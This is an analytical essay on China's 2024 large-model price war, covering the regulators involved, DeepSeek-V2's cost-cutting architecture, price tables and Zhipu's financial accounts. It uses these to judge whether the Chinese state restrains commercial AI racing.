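# The 2024 Chinese large-model price war as evidence on whether the state restrains AI racing

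## The claim that state oversight slows commercial racing in AI

In May 2024 DeepSeek, a small Chinese start-up with ties to the hedge fund High-Flyer, released a new large language model at a price far below its rivals'. Within weeks ByteDance, Alibaba, Baidu, Tencent and others cut their own prices or made models free. *The race to lead China's AI sector heats up* (Lim, 2024) reported cuts of up to 97% at Alibaba. The price war bears on the claim that China's party-state can command its companies and will therefore hold back a commercial race in AI.

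Racing here means competition in which developers give up precautions, such as testing or delay, to get ahead of rivals. A firm that slows down alone loses customers, so each has a reason to hurry even if all would prefer a slower pace. A government can remove that reason by making everyone wait, and Chinese officials have intervened more forcefully than that. *China's AI Policy at the Crossroads* (Singer and Sheehan, 2025) describes how, in the crackdown of 2020 to 2022, the authorities stopped the payments company Ant Group's share listing at the last minute, fined Alibaba $2.8 billion and investigated the ride-hailing firm Didi just after it listed in the United States.

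The claim matters outside China because a popular argument assumes it is false. In *How China Thinks About AI*, Thompson (2026) describes the version he often hears, which is that America must slow AI development before a machine escapes human control, but it cannot slow down unless China does, and China won't, so America can't. The premise that China won't slow down is partly a forecast of what the Chinese state will do when its firms race. Chinese firms have raced before, so some evidence on this already exists.

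### What the firms sell

Most of the price cuts applied to API access, which lets a business's software call a model, with the business paying by use. Usage is billed by the token, a small piece of text. Lim notes that for ChatGPT, 1,000 tokens come to about 750 English words. In Chinese, a token is roughly a character or a word. ByteDance's new price of 0.0008 yuan per 1,000 tokens is 0.8 yuan, or about 10 US cents, per million.

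Each time a provider runs a trained model for a customer, it pays an inference cost, mostly for chips and electricity. The provider pays separately for training, before the model has any customers. Chinese law forbids some forms of selling below cost, which means charging less than the cost of supply.

Officials and commentators in China use the term *neijuan*, or involution, for competition that consumes resources and profits without improving products. Lin (2026), in *Forged in a Knife Fight*, applies it to AI price wars, the poaching of researchers and provincial governments' funding of competing local champions.

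### The case that oversight slows firms

A year before the price war, Toner, Xiao and Ding argued in *The Illusion of China's AI Prowess* (2023) that Chinese developers worked under far tighter limits than American ones. They disagreed with Americans who feared that regulation at home would give China the lead, including former Google chief Eric Schmidt, who had claimed in 2021 that "China is not busy stopping things because of regulation."

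The argument starts from the difficulty of censoring chatbots, which follow their users onto any topic. The available methods for keeping a model off a topic are imprecise, so they also make it less useful. Because a slip can bring severe consequences in China, firms there accept a less useful model to reduce the risk. Baidu's Ernie Bot, for instance, gave canned answers to questions about Xi Jinping. Draft rules from April 2023 would have imposed an even heavier burden by requiring developers to verify the truth of their training data.

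That argument has held up only in part. The regulator softened the draft within three months. Toner, Xiao and Ding also reported Chinese researchers' estimate that their country's models trailed by at least two or three years, whereas Singer and Sheehan place DeepSeek's R1 model at the global frontier by early 2025. If oversight slowed Chinese firms, it did not keep them far behind. They might have moved even faster without it, but nobody can observe this directly.

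The Strategist's *To win the AI race, China aims for a controlled intelligence explosion* argues instead that the party's instincts towards overregulation and cautious incrementalism could hinder the leadership's ambitions, even though Xi wants AI to develop quickly.

Both arguments describe a slowdown that the state need not intend. In another version of the claim, the leadership slows firms on purpose, for safety. The Economist's *Is Xi an AI doomer?* (2024), published three months after the price war began, collected signs of this. Senior scientists with access to the party, such as the Turing award winner Andrew Yao, were warning of existential risk. A party meeting in July 2024 called for monitoring of AI safety. A study guide for officials, which Xi reportedly edited, told them to "abandon uninhibited growth that comes at the cost of sacrificing safety".

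The same article also reports opposing pressures, which look stronger. Most security officials thought falling behind America was the greater danger, the science ministry and the economic planners wanted speed, and a national AI law was dropped from the year's agenda because the agencies disagreed. Sheehan (2024), in *China's Views on AI Safety Are Changing—Quickly*, likewise found that safety was becoming a higher priority for Beijing but was still tied to geopolitical competition. Chinese institutions describe less tension. Tsinghua CISS's *Beyond the AI race*, for example, credits the country with a growing emphasis on balancing development with safety. This is good evidence of how official China describes itself, but weak evidence of what an agency does when two firms undercut each other.

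### The case that it does not

Angela Huyue Zhang, a legal scholar then at the University of Hong Kong, draws the opposite conclusion from the same rules. *The Promise and Perils of China's Regulation of Artificial Intelligence* (Zhang 2024) compares the April 2023 draft with the final Interim Measures of that July. The final text replaced a requirement that output be truthful with a call for appropriate measures and due diligence. It dropped a three-month deadline for retraining a model that had produced illegal content. It also covers only services open to the public, which leaves out AI for enterprises and for research.

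On Zhang's reading, that exemption left much of the market in which prices collapsed outside the main generative AI rules, because ByteDance and Baidu aimed their offers at business users. How much of it was exempt depends on what those customers built, since the rules apply once a business offers a public chatbot.

Zhang attributes the leniency to the state's interests. The government invests in AI firms, supplies them and buys from them. American limits on chip exports had raised the stakes of the technology contest, and a weak economy made officials reluctant to frighten investors again after a crackdown that had wiped more than $1 trillion off the value of Chinese technology companies. In her view, the law mainly served to signal to agencies, courts and firms that the supporters of growth had won. She adds, citing the consultancy Concordia AI, that intense competition was leading Chinese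 firms to give AI safety a lower priority.

In an interview with The Wire China in spring 2024, she turned this into a forecast. She said Chinese regulators answer to the leadership and avoid contradicting its signals. They do too little while the leadership favours growth, then too much when its priorities change, to prove their loyalty. For AI, she said, "We are at a stage where the regulators will tend to do too little." Because she made this forecast shortly before the price war, it carries more weight than explanations that came afterwards. But her evidence concerned content, data and copyright, and regulators who are lenient in those areas may not be lenient on pricing.

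Lin denies the claim on different grounds. He accepts that Beijing has the legal means to compel firms, but argues that it cannot fully control the price wars, the poaching or the provinces. More than thirty provincial governments back AI firms of their own choosing, often against national priorities. Jeffrey Ding, who co-wrote with Toner and Xiao, takes a compatible view in Asterisk's *What We Get Wrong About AI & China*. He rejects the picture of a centralised Chinese AI policy and points to conflicting local, bureaucratic and corporate interests. This is consistent with his position in the work with Toner and Xiao, because rules can burden developers even if no one in government controls the pace.

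By September 2026 the dispute had moved to whether China would join a deliberate slowdown like the one just proposed by Dario Amodei, head of the American developer Anthropic. Chan (2026), in *China is scared of AI*, wrote that Chinese companies were trying to speed up to close the gap with American models, and that state rules aimed mainly at political and social risks. In a hostile article in the state-run Global Times, *US AI 'slow down vs no moratorium' is not real conflict*, Qi (2026) cited Chinese experts who saw an effort to contain China behind both sides of the American debate. Sheehan and Zhuang (2026), in *What Does China Think About an AI Slowdown?*, also found official pushback, but they found more scepticism than outright rejection among Chinese technologists and policy specialists.

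Singer and Sheehan offer a way to reconcile the two camps. They argue that Chinese AI policy moves in cycles, with the leadership loosening control for the sake of growth when it feels technologically behind and tightening it when it feels strong. They date one loose period from late 2022, when ChatGPT appeared, to early 2025. The price war of May 2024 falls well inside that period, which makes it a rather weak test of the claim. Even a state that restrains its firms in other years would probably have left them alone then.

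### Which agency could have acted

The State Administration for Market Regulation (SAMR), which enforces competition, pricing and consumer law, has primary responsibility for pricing. It can open a formal case or summon firms to a regulatory talk (*yuetan*), where officials tell them to change their conduct. A talk takes far less time and evidence than a formal case.

The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC) registers public generative AI services and polices their content. It grew out of the party's propaganda department and draws its authority from a commission that Xi chairs. An agency with this background would not normally concern itself with low token prices, although Zhang notes that the CAC has expanded into price discrimination and share offerings, so the limits of its remit are loose.

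The National Development and Reform Commission (NDRC) plans the economy and helps set price policy. It was listed second, after the CAC, among the seven agencies that signed the Interim Measures, and Singer and Sheehan read this as a sign of its growing influence over AI. The National Data Administration, which opened in October 2023 to coordinate data resources and the digital economy, is under the NDRC. The Ministry of Industry and Information Technology (MIIT) oversees the telecoms, software and manufacturing industries. Observers disagree about its priorities. Zhang counts it among the supporters of growth, while The Economist reports that it was asking researchers to test models for threats to humans.

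A planner may see cheap tokens as a subsidy that somebody else pays to every factory that adopts AI, while a competition official may see the same low price as a way of driving out smaller rivals.

### Price, capability and care

AI firms compete on price, on capability (what the model can do) and on care (how much testing, delay and restriction a developer accepts before and after release). The claim that the state restrains racing is about care, so the price war of May 2024 does not show whether it is true.

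Suppose a hypothetical firm sells 10 trillion tokens a year at 10 yuan per million, with an inference cost of 8 yuan per million. It has 20 million yuan left after inference costs and spends 5 million of it on safety tests. Its engineers then cut the inference cost to 3 yuan, and the firm lowers its price to 5. At the same volume, it still has 20 million yuan left, so it can fund the same tests at half the price per token.

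If the engineers find nothing and the firm still charges 5 yuan to keep its customers, it loses 30 million yuan a year, and cutting the testing budget becomes tempting. A large company can cover the loss with income from advertising or cloud services, but a start-up may have no such income. A firm can also take less care without changing its price, by releasing two months early.

The state can slow the use of an AI product without trying to influence its price. When users across China took up OpenClaw, an AI agent able to act on their devices, regulators banned it in banks and other sensitive sectors for fear of hackers and leaks. *Technological trade-offs* describes the official wish to slow an AI application as unusual. The ban still restrained deployment in a way that price data alone would not show.

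### Three hypotheses about the state

In this test, state restraint means any state action that makes firms compete less hard than they otherwise would, whatever the motive. Action to protect small companies from ruin counts as much as action prompted by fear of dangerous models. The state could instead tolerate the price cuts by leaving them alone, or push firms on by welcoming the cuts with praise, money or other encouragement.

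| Conduct in a price war | If the state restrains | If the state stands aside | If the state pushes firms on |
|---|---|---|---|
| SAMR | Summons firms, opens a case or warns against below-cost sales | Takes no action | Takes no action, or defends low prices |
| NDRC, MIIT and the National Data Administration | Warn of waste and involution | Stay silent or merely describe the market | Praise cheap models and urge wider use |
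| Public money | Comes with conditions against undercutting | Does not change with the price cuts | Flows to firms that cut, or to their customers |
| CAC release checks | Grow slower or stricter as launches multiply | Keep their pace | Grow faster or lighter |

Different parts of the state may fall in different columns. A province can fund a price-cutter while the ministries in Beijing look on.

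The table also shows why silence is hard to interpret. SAMR's inaction is consistent with a state that stands aside or one that is pleased with the result. It can even be consistent with a state that restrains firms, if officials warn them privately or act late, as Zhang's account of earlier crackdowns suggests. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the probability of a month of public silence is 50% if the state restrains firms, 95% if it stands aside and 80% if it pushes them on. Someone who began with equal confidence in all three would end at about 22%, 42% and 36%. The silence would make restraint less likely but would do little to distinguish the other two possibilities.

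Official praise and funding can show whether the state encouraged the price war or only tolerated it. Judging whether regulators chose to stay silent requires comparing the 2024 price war with others in which the same regulators intervened, and with AI price wars from years when the leadership felt less need to catch up.

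## How prices fell between May and December 2024

Prices for Chinese large models were already falling gradually before the price war. KrASIA's *LLM prices hit rock bottom in China*, published during it, describes the 2023 reductions as the ordinary result of more efficient training and growing scale. In November 2023, for instance, Baidu began counting each Chinese character as one token, which lowered its prices by 20%. The market was also crowded. According to 吴 and 崔's *大模型为何纷纷降价* (2024), the head of the National Data Administration said in March 2024 that China had more than 100 models with at least a billion parameters (the numbers that a model learns in training).

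### The cuts of May

DeepSeek released its V2 model on 6 May, charging 1 yuan per million tokens of input (the text a customer sends) and 2 yuan per million tokens of output (the text the model generates). Providers price the two separately because they use different amounts of computing. At the time, Baidu charged 120 yuan per million output tokens for its top model, Ernie 4.0.

The start-up Zhipu responded first, and ByteDance launched its Doubao models for businesses four days later. Alibaba undercut ByteDance on 21 May, and Baidu made two of its models free within four hours. Tencent and iFlytek, a company best known for speech recognition, followed the next day. The table gives prices in yuan per million tokens.

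| Date (2024) | Company and model | Old price | New price |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 May | DeepSeek-V2 | New model | 1 input, 2 output |
| 11 May | Zhipu GLM-3 Turbo | 5 | 1 |
| 15 May | ByteDance Doubao Pro | New offer | 0.8 input |
| 21 May | Alibaba Qwen-Long | 20 input, 20 output | 0.5 input, 2 output |
| 21 May | Baidu Ernie Speed and Ernie Lite | Paid | Free |
| 22 May | iFlytek Spark Lite | Paid | Free |
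| 22 May | Tencent Hunyuan-Lite | 8 | Free |
| 22 May | Tencent Hunyuan-Standard | 10 input, 10 output | 4.5 input, 5 output |
| 22 May | Tencent Hunyuan-Pro | 100 input | 30 input, output unchanged |

Alibaba's announcement covered more than Qwen-Long. *AI Pilot*, Alibaba Cloud's page for its own event series, lists price cuts to nine commercial and open-source models. An Alibaba executive said that at the new price, 1 yuan bought 2 million tokens, about as much text as five copies of a standard Chinese dictionary.

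Tencent cut the input price of Hunyuan-Standard by 55%, from 10 yuan to 4.5, according to an itemised report of its notice on Futu, a brokerage's news service. 吴 and 崔 also put the cut at 55%, but Zheng (2024), in *Tencent, iFlytek Join China's LLM Price War*, put it at almost 88%. Zheng seems to have used the discount for Hunyuan-Standard-256k, a separate version for very long texts, which fell by 87.5% to 15 yuan. Deng, in *Tencent is latest Chinese tech giant to enter LLM price war*, reported from the same announcement that the "standard versions" would fall by 50 to 87.5%, a range that covers both cuts.

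The most quoted percentage of the month compared ByteDance's price with other companies' prices, rather than with its own earlier price. ByteDance advertised Doubao Pro as 99.3% cheaper than the industry average, which the company took to be 120 yuan per million tokens, according to *ByteDance's Volcano Engine Starts Price War in China's Enterprise LLMs Sector* (Lv, 2024). Doubao Pro's price of 0.8 yuan is about 0.7% of 120 yuan, so the percentage is correct for that average. But Wallstreetcn's *Alibaba Cloud triggers a fierce battle* (2024) traces the 120 yuan to one of Alibaba's most expensive models. DeepSeek's input price was 1 yuan by then, so Doubao was 20% cheaper than DeepSeek.

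iFlytek's offer also looks different in common units. It advertised its better models, Spark Pro and Max, from 0.21 yuan per 10,000 tokens, which is 21 yuan per million. That is slightly more than Qwen-Long had cost before Alibaba cut it.

### How DeepSeek-V2 lowered the cost of inference

DeepSeek's price depended on two changes to its model's design. One reduced the computing needed for each token, and the other reduced the memory needed to process long texts.

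A language model generates text one token at a time. In a conventional model, every token passes through all the parameters. V2 instead uses a mixture of experts, which divides large parts of the model into many smaller networks called experts. For each token, a small component called a router scores the experts and sends the token only to the few with the highest scores. The computation needed for each token then depends on how many parameters process it, which can be far fewer than the total.

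V2 has 236 billion parameters in all. As a simplified example, a mixture-of-experts model with 200 billion parameters might use 20 billion of them for each token. Each parameter in use requires roughly two arithmetic operations per token, so the model needs about 40 billion operations per token instead of the 400 billion it would need if it used every parameter. It still has to keep all 200 billion parameters in the chips' memory, because the next token may go to different experts.

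The other change dealt with memory. To generate each token, a model draws on the earlier text through a mechanism called attention. To avoid reprocessing that text each time, it stores two lists of numbers, a key and a value, for every earlier token in every layer. The key is used to calculate how relevant the token is, and the value holds the information the token contributes. Standard attention runs in many parallel units called heads, each with its own key and value. With *n* heads and *d* numbers in each list, the model stores 2 × *n* × *d* numbers per token in each layer. The store grows with the length of the text, and every customer the chip is serving needs a separate one.

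DeepSeek's version, multi-head latent attention, stores one shorter list of *c* numbers instead and works out the keys and values from it. This reduces the memory needed to *c* / (2 × *n* × *d*) of the standard amount. For illustration, with 32 heads (*n*) of 128 numbers each (*d*), standard attention would store 8,192 numbers per token in each layer, and a compressed list of 600 would take up about 7% of that. ChinaTalk's *Deepseek*, a translation of a July 2024 interview with the company's founder, Liang Wenfeng, gives the real model's memory use as 5 to 13% of the standard design's.

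Saving memory lowers the price of a token because a chip can then serve more customers at once. Suppose a group of chips has 40 gigabytes left after loading the model, and each long request needs 2 gigabytes for its store. The chips can handle 20 requests at once. If compression cuts the need to 0.2 gigabytes, they can handle 200. At each step the chips read the model's parameters from memory once for all the requests, so the cost per request falls as more are handled together. In practice the gain is less than tenfold, because at some point the chips run out of computing power instead of memory.

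Liang said the attention design began as one young researcher's idea and that a team then spent months making it work. According to the introduction to the same interview, V2 reduced inference costs to 1 yuan per million tokens, about a seventieth of the figure for OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo. But 1 yuan was V2's price for input, and if Liang was earning a small margin on it, as he claimed, the cost was somewhat lower.

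If that is right, DeepSeek is like the hypothetical firm whose engineers cut its inference cost, and its low prices are not evidence that it took less care. Its rivals matched those prices within days, but that does not show that they had found similar savings.

### What one job cost

Because input prices fell further than output prices, the saving depended on the mix of input and output in a customer's work. Qwen-Long's price fell from 20 yuan to 0.5 yuan per million input tokens, and from 20 yuan to 2 yuan per million output tokens. For a company summarising long documents, a job with 10 million input tokens and 1 million output tokens therefore cost 220 yuan before the cut and 7 yuan afterwards.

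| Model | Input (yuan) | Output (yuan) | Total (yuan) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-Long before 21 May | 200 | 20 | 220 |
| Qwen-Long after 21 May | 5 | 2 | 7 |
| DeepSeek-V2 | 10 | 2 | 12 |
| Hunyuan-Standard after 22 May | 45 | 5 | 50 |

Before Alibaba cut its prices, a company sending 10 million tokens and receiving 1 million would have paid it 220 yuan. The cut lowered that bill by almost 97%, to less than DeepSeek charged. A company sending 1 million tokens and receiving 10 million would also have paid 220 yuan before the cut, but afterward it would have paid 20.5 yuan at Alibaba and 21 yuan at DeepSeek. Alibaba had matched DeepSeek's output price and undercut it only on input, the price to which its headline 97% cut applied.

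A small customer would hardly have noticed the 5 yuan difference between Alibaba and DeepSeek on the summarising job. At a thousand such jobs a day, the difference would be 5,000 yuan, though a business might still pay that for better summaries. The table does not compare quality. Alibaba described Qwen-Long as equal to GPT-4, and China Daily put its price at about one four-hundredth of GPT-4's, but the comparison depends on Alibaba's own rating of its model.

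### What did not get cheaper

The firms made their deepest cuts to lighter and general-purpose models. Two researchers at the Chinese think tank CCID found that the free models were mostly lightweight, while prices stayed the same for high-performance models for specialised tasks or images (王 and 王, 2024, *人工智能大模型“价格战”的原因及影响分析*). Zhipu cut the price of its entry-level GLM-3 Turbo but continued to charge 100 yuan per million tokens for GLM-4 and GLM-4V, which it sold to enterprises. At that rate for both input and output, the summarising job would have cost 1,100 yuan.

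Liang likewise said that Zhipu's models comparable to V2 stayed expensive. He considered ByteDance the first real follower because it cut the price of its flagship to DeepSeek's level. Baidu also left Ernie 4.0 out of its free offer.

The cuts also left out the services that businesses buy along with a model. 王 and 王 found no change in the prices of training, deployment or fine-tuning (further training on a customer's own data). Baidu's cloud platform let customers call certain models for free but charged by use for deploying, fine-tuning and evaluating them, managing data and connecting plug-ins.

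The May 2024 price cuts could eliminate almost the whole bill for a company that wanted a model to sort customer complaints. A bank saved much less if it wanted its own version, trained on its documents and running on dedicated servers. The headline percentages describe the first kind of customer's savings, so they exaggerate how much cheaper AI became for Chinese businesses as a whole.

### The later rounds of 2024

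On 5 September Tencent launched Hunyuan Turbo at half the price of the model it replaced, for both input and output. Tencent said the new model also cost half as much to run, according to 环球网's *腾讯推出新一代大模型“混元Turbo” 定价低 50%* (2024). If so, Tencent passed on the saving and its percentage margin did not change.

Two weeks later Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu, promised further price cuts. He told the company's annual cloud conference that the cost of inference was critical to the spread of AI applications, according to Yicai Global's *Alibaba’s Cloud Computing Arm to Keep Slashing AI Model Prices, CEO Says*.

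In December, companies cut prices for models that interpret images, which the May cuts had largely left out. ByteDance released a Doubao vision model on 18 December and claimed it was 85% cheaper than the industry average. On 31 December, Alibaba cut the prices of its own vision models in what it called its third round of cuts that year. The price of Qwen-VL-Max fell by 85% to 3 yuan per million tokens, and the price of the less capable Qwen-VL-Plus fell by 81% to 1.5 yuan.

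Alibaba's new price for Qwen-VL-Max probably only matched the price of ByteDance's Doubao vision model, although SiliconANGLE's *Alibaba Cloud announces aggressive LLM price cuts* (2025) reported that it vastly undercut rivals such as ByteDance. A second report on Futu lists the Doubao model at 30 yuan per million tokens, but also says that 1 yuan was enough to process 284 images. At 30 yuan, each image would use only about 117 tokens, roughly a tenth of what Alibaba's figures imply for an image of the same size. The price was probably 3 yuan, with the decimal point misplaced in the report. If so, Qwen-VL-Plus was half the price of Doubao.

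Tencent's price cut in September came with a new model and a stated saving. Alibaba's cut in December looks much more like a reaction to a rival, because it came 13 days after that rival's launch and brought one of Alibaba's models to what was probably the rival's price.

The later rounds of price cuts make the year a better test of the state's conduct than May alone. The first wave lasted 16 days, from DeepSeek's launch to Tencent's announcement, so an agency that did nothing in that time might have been slow to act. By 31 December, officials had had more than seven months to object, and the large companies were still cutting prices.

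### The reasons the firms gave

Liang denied that he had meant to start a price war and said the reaction surprised him. He told his interviewer that DeepSeek had calculated its costs and added a small margin, aiming neither to subsidise customers nor to make exorbitant profits. He said the price was low because research on new model designs had reduced DeepSeek's costs and because he thought AI should be affordable to everyone. Winning customers from rivals was not the main purpose, he said, because DeepSeek was aiming for artificial general intelligence, a system with broadly human abilities, and regarded selling access to its models as a sideline.

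This is a flattering account from an interested party, but it fits DeepSeek's situation. The company had no consumer app at the time and was not looking for outside investors, so it had less use for a large customer base than its rivals did. Two years later, ChinaTalk's *The DeepSeek Thesis* used leaked minutes of an investor meeting to describe Liang in similar terms, as someone who sincerely holds an unusual worldview and gives commercial trends little weight. Neither source can confirm that the margin existed.

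Liang said that the big companies' models cost much more to run than his, that he had not expected anyone to match his price at a loss, and that the contest had turned into the kind of subsidy-burning seen in the internet era. Tan Dai, the president of ByteDance's cloud arm, Volcano Engine, disputed this, saying that the company had achieved its prices through technical improvements, not merely through subsidies or by trading losses for revenue. 王 and 王 list mixture-of-experts models and spreading inference across many machines among ByteDance's methods for cutting costs. Determining whether those savings were enough to cover the price cuts would require the companies' accounts.

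Tan also had a reason to want heavy use of the model, regardless of the revenue per token. He argued that a good model needs heavy use to improve and that such use lowers the cost per token. When he launched Doubao in May, it was processing 120 billion text tokens a day. By December it was processing more than 4 trillion, about 33 times as many. Low prices may have contributed to that growth, but so did ByteDance's own products. The company had built the model into more than 50 of its services, and its Doubao chatbot grew from 1.73 million monthly users in February to almost 60 million in November.

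Outside observers put more weight on rivalry. Zhang Junlin, a research head at the social media company Sina Weibo, said that when one internet company cuts prices, the others must follow or fall behind, because their models had become too similar for any company to rely on better technology. Fu Sheng, chief executive of the app developer Cheetah Mobile, thought the large companies were using cheap models to attract customers for their cloud services. Baidu's combination of free models and paid services is consistent with this. 王 and 王 add that low prices bring in user data that developers can use to improve their models.

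These explanations are compatible, and costs were falling outside China too. 王 and 王 count four price cuts at OpenAI by the middle of 2024, although they note that Microsoft, Google, Meta and Amazon had not joined in, nor had Huawei in China. So Chinese prices would probably have fallen during 2024 even without a price war. Rivalry better explains the timing, because a company cannot halve its costs within four hours of a competitor's announcement.

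Some firms refused to take part. On 21 May, the day of Alibaba's cut, Kai-Fu Lee said that his start-up 01.AI would keep its newest model, Yi-Large, at 20 yuan per million tokens. He said he would not base his prices on such offers, because price wars end in losses for everyone. Yi-Large therefore cost as much as Alibaba's Qwen-Long had before the cut, and 40 times Qwen-Long's new price for input.

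吴 and 崔 found that most start-ups made the same choice. Lee expected the use of large models to surge in the second half of 2025, but the start-ups had no cloud business that could profit from free models. Fu Sheng concluded that they would have to find a new business model, and Liang expected only two or three of DeepSeek's six main start-up rivals to survive.

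## Who paid for the cuts: costs, losses and Zhipu's accounts

Liang believed that the large companies were matching his prices at a loss. If he was right, a market regulator may have had grounds to act against below-cost pricing, but it had none if the companies were only passing on savings.

Who paid for the cuts depends on which costs one counts. A developer can charge more for each token than inference costs and still lose billions of yuan a year on training and research.

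### The evidence that costs fell

Baidu claimed that the inference cost of its Ernie models had fallen to 1% of its earlier level, according to 王 and 王. With a saving that large, Baidu could have cut its prices by 99% and kept the same percentage margin. In the United States, OpenAI's repeated cuts lowered its price per token by nearly 90% between March 2023 and November 2024, according to *Prices Tumble*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI.

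Baidu, Tencent and iFlytek provided their free models below cost, because no saving could reduce the cost of running them to zero. They had to recover the money from other sales.

DeepSeek published the most detailed cost figures on 1 March 2025, covering 24 hours in late February. Its V3 and R1 models occupied an average of 226.75 nodes, each with eight Nvidia H800 chips, according to Pandaily's *DeepSeek Discloses A Theoretical Cost-Profit Ratio of 545%*. At DeepSeek's assumed rent of $2 per chip per hour, those 1,814 chips would cost $87,072 for the day.

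DeepSeek calculated hypothetical revenue by pricing every token at R1's rates, which Analytics Vidhya's *DeepSeek #OpenSourceWeek Day 6* (2025) lists. The technology news site The Decoder reported that the models processed 608 billion input tokens and generated 168 billion output tokens. For 56.3% of the input, they could reuse stored (cached) results from text they had already processed, which is much cheaper.

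| Type of token | Volume (billions) | R1 price per million | Revenue at that price |
|---|---|---|---|
| Input from the cache | 342 | $0.14 | $47,900 |
| Other input | 266 | $0.55 | $146,100 |
| Output | 168 | $2.19 | $367,900 |

These amounts total about $562,000, almost six and a half times the cost. DeepSeek stated the profit as 545% of cost. It was 84.5% of revenue, the measure accountants use for gross margin.

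DeepSeek said its real revenue was "substantially lower" than the hypothetical figure, according to Capital Brief's *China's DeepSeek reveals massive 'theoretical' margins*. In *LLM price war may lead to 'catfish effect'*, Li (2025) quotes Gartner analyst Zhang Tong on the reasons: V3 was cheaper than R1, the website and app were free, and customers received discounts at night. Zhang still thought that an efficient developer could profit at low prices. DeepSeek needed to collect only 15.5% of the hypothetical revenue to cover the assumed rent.

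The calculation leaves out training and research staff. It also assumes that DeepSeek had other work for idle chips. The models used 278 nodes at peak, and at night the company moved spare ones to research. A provider with no other use for spare nodes would have paid for all 278 around the clock, or $106,752 a day.

At about 7.25 yuan to the dollar, the day's computing cost roughly 630,000 yuan. For the same traffic, DeepSeek would have billed 944,000 yuan at V2's launch prices of May 2024, but only 640,000 yuan at the price Alibaba set for Qwen-Long that month. So even with the efficiency it had reached by early 2025, DeepSeek would barely have covered its computing costs at Alibaba's price. The comparison is rough, because the models differ and Qwen-Long may have been cheaper to run than R1. Still, it makes Liang's suspicion plausible, since Alibaba set that price nine months earlier, within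 about two weeks of V2's release.

### What the large companies could afford

The cloud businesses that could cover losses on cheap tokens were themselves in a slowing market. Growth in the cloud market for corporate clients fell from 15.9% in the first half of 2023 to 9.5% in the second. Caixin's *Chinese Tech Giants Bet Big on AI to Boost Cloud Business* (2024) describes the price cuts as an attempt to revive that growth amid competition from China's telecoms operators.

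The sums at risk were small for companies of this size. Baidu's cloud revenue was 4.7 billion yuan in the first quarter of 2024, and AI models and other generative AI services brought in 6.9% of that, or about 324 million yuan. The consultancy Frost & Sullivan put the entire Chinese market for large language models at 5.3 billion yuan in 2024, little more than Baidu's cloud revenue in that quarter.

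The companies could afford a subsidy, but this does not prove that they paid one, since free models can bring in customers for paid cloud services. API sales were such a small part of these businesses that cloud profits would look much the same whether the companies sold tokens slightly above cost or well below it.

### Zhipu's API business after May 2024

The evidence is clearer for Zhipu, the first company to respond to DeepSeek's prices. Zhipu had to publish its accounts to list its shares in Hong Kong in January 2026, and it reports its API business separately from the models it installs on customers' own servers. The table gives amounts in millions of yuan. Gross margin is the share of revenue left after the direct costs of serving customers, which at Zhipu include computing, service staff wages and depreciation. The 2026 figures come from the company's *Interim Results Announcement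 for the Six Months Ended June 30, 2026* (2026).

| Period | Revenue | Research and development | Net loss | API gross margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 57 | 84 | 144 | 76.1% |
| 2023 | 125 | 529 | 788 | 31.0% |
| 2024 | 312 | 2,195 | 2,958 | 3.4% |
| 2025 | 724 | 3,180 | 4,718 | 18.9% |
| First half of 2026 | 954 | 2,131 | 2,072 | 24.6% |

The API margin had already dropped by 45 percentage points in 2023, before the price war. That drop means little, because API revenue in 2022 was only 2.6 million yuan and a few customers could have changed the margin substantially.

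Half-yearly figures separate the months before and after the cuts better than annual ones. Zhipu published first-half and full-year results for both 2024 and 2025, so subtracting the first half from the full year gives the second half of each year.

| Half-year | API revenue (million yuan) | Direct cost (million yuan) | Gross margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| First half of 2024 | 18.1 | 12.9 | 28.6% |
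| Second half of 2024 | 30.4 | 33.9 | −11.7% |
| First half of 2025 | 29.1 | 29.2 | −0.4% |
| Second half of 2025 | 161.3 | 125.2 | 22.4% |
| First half of 2026 | 825.2 | 622.2 | 24.6% |

In the second half of 2024, Zhipu spent about 112 yuan serving its API customers for every 100 yuan they paid, not counting research. The full-year margin was still positive, at 3.4%, because the profit from the first half offset the loss from the second.

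The loss does not prove that each additional token cost more than its price, since some direct costs, such as wages, do not rise with every request. The true subsidy could also have been larger. 王 and 王 report that Zhipu gave each new user of its platform 25 million free tokens. If Zhipu counted the cost of these tokens as marketing, the API margin excludes it. Its selling and marketing expenses almost quadrupled in 2024, to 387 million yuan, though the company attributed the increase to staff and advertising.

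Based on the published figures, Zhipu's gross loss on API sales in that half-year was about 3.6 million yuan. Its total loss for 2024 was 2,958 million yuan. If it had kept its 2023 margin of 31% throughout 2024 with the same costs, it would have earned about 19 million yuan more, less than 1% of the year's loss.

Research and development accounts for most of the rest. Zhipu lost a great deal of money trying to build better models and very little selling tokens cheaply, so a regulator who had forced API prices back up in 2024 would have barely changed its finances.

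### How a price cut moves a margin

If *p* is the price of a million tokens and *c* the cost of serving them, the gross margin is 1 − *c*/*p*. It stays the same when price and cost fall by the same percentage, and shrinks when the price falls faster.

A hypothetical provider that charges 10 yuan and has a cost of 7 yuan earns a margin of 30%. If it halves its price to 5 yuan and its engineers reduce the cost by 40%, to 4.2 yuan, the margin falls to 16%. If they reduce the cost by only 20%, to 5.6 yuan, the margin falls to −12%.

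Zhipu's direct cost per yuan of API revenue rose 56%, from 0.71 yuan in the first half of 2024 to 1.12 yuan in the second. If its average price halved between those periods, its unit cost fell by only 22%. If its average price fell by 80%, as the list price of GLM-3 Turbo did, its unit cost fell by 69%, but its API sales still went from a gross profit to a gross loss. So Tan Dai could be right that technical improvements made ByteDance's prices possible, and Liang could also be right that rivals were subsidizing their prices.

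In 2026 Zhipu said that its inference cost per token had fallen by 80% since the start of the year and that its average API price had risen by about 101%. By the same formula, those changes would lift its margin from 22.4% in the second half of 2025 to about 92%, but Zhipu reported 24.6%. Timing explains part of the gap, because the reported margin is a six-month average, while the cost and price figures compare the start of the year with a later date. The cost figure may also cover only the models that Zhipu runs on Chinese chips. A company's claimed percentage cut in costs is therefore poor evidence about its profits, and this applies to Baidu's 2024 claim as well.

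### Other developers

MiniMax, another start-up, spent $189 million on research and development in 2024, 6.2 times its revenue, compared with 7 times at Zhipu. Its net loss grew from $269 million in 2023 to $465 million in 2024. The company attributed the growth in its operating expenses mainly to the cloud computing it bought for training. Revenue then grew faster than research and development spending, which fell to 3.4 times revenue in the first nine months of 2025, but the net loss for those months was $512 million, already more than in all of 2024.

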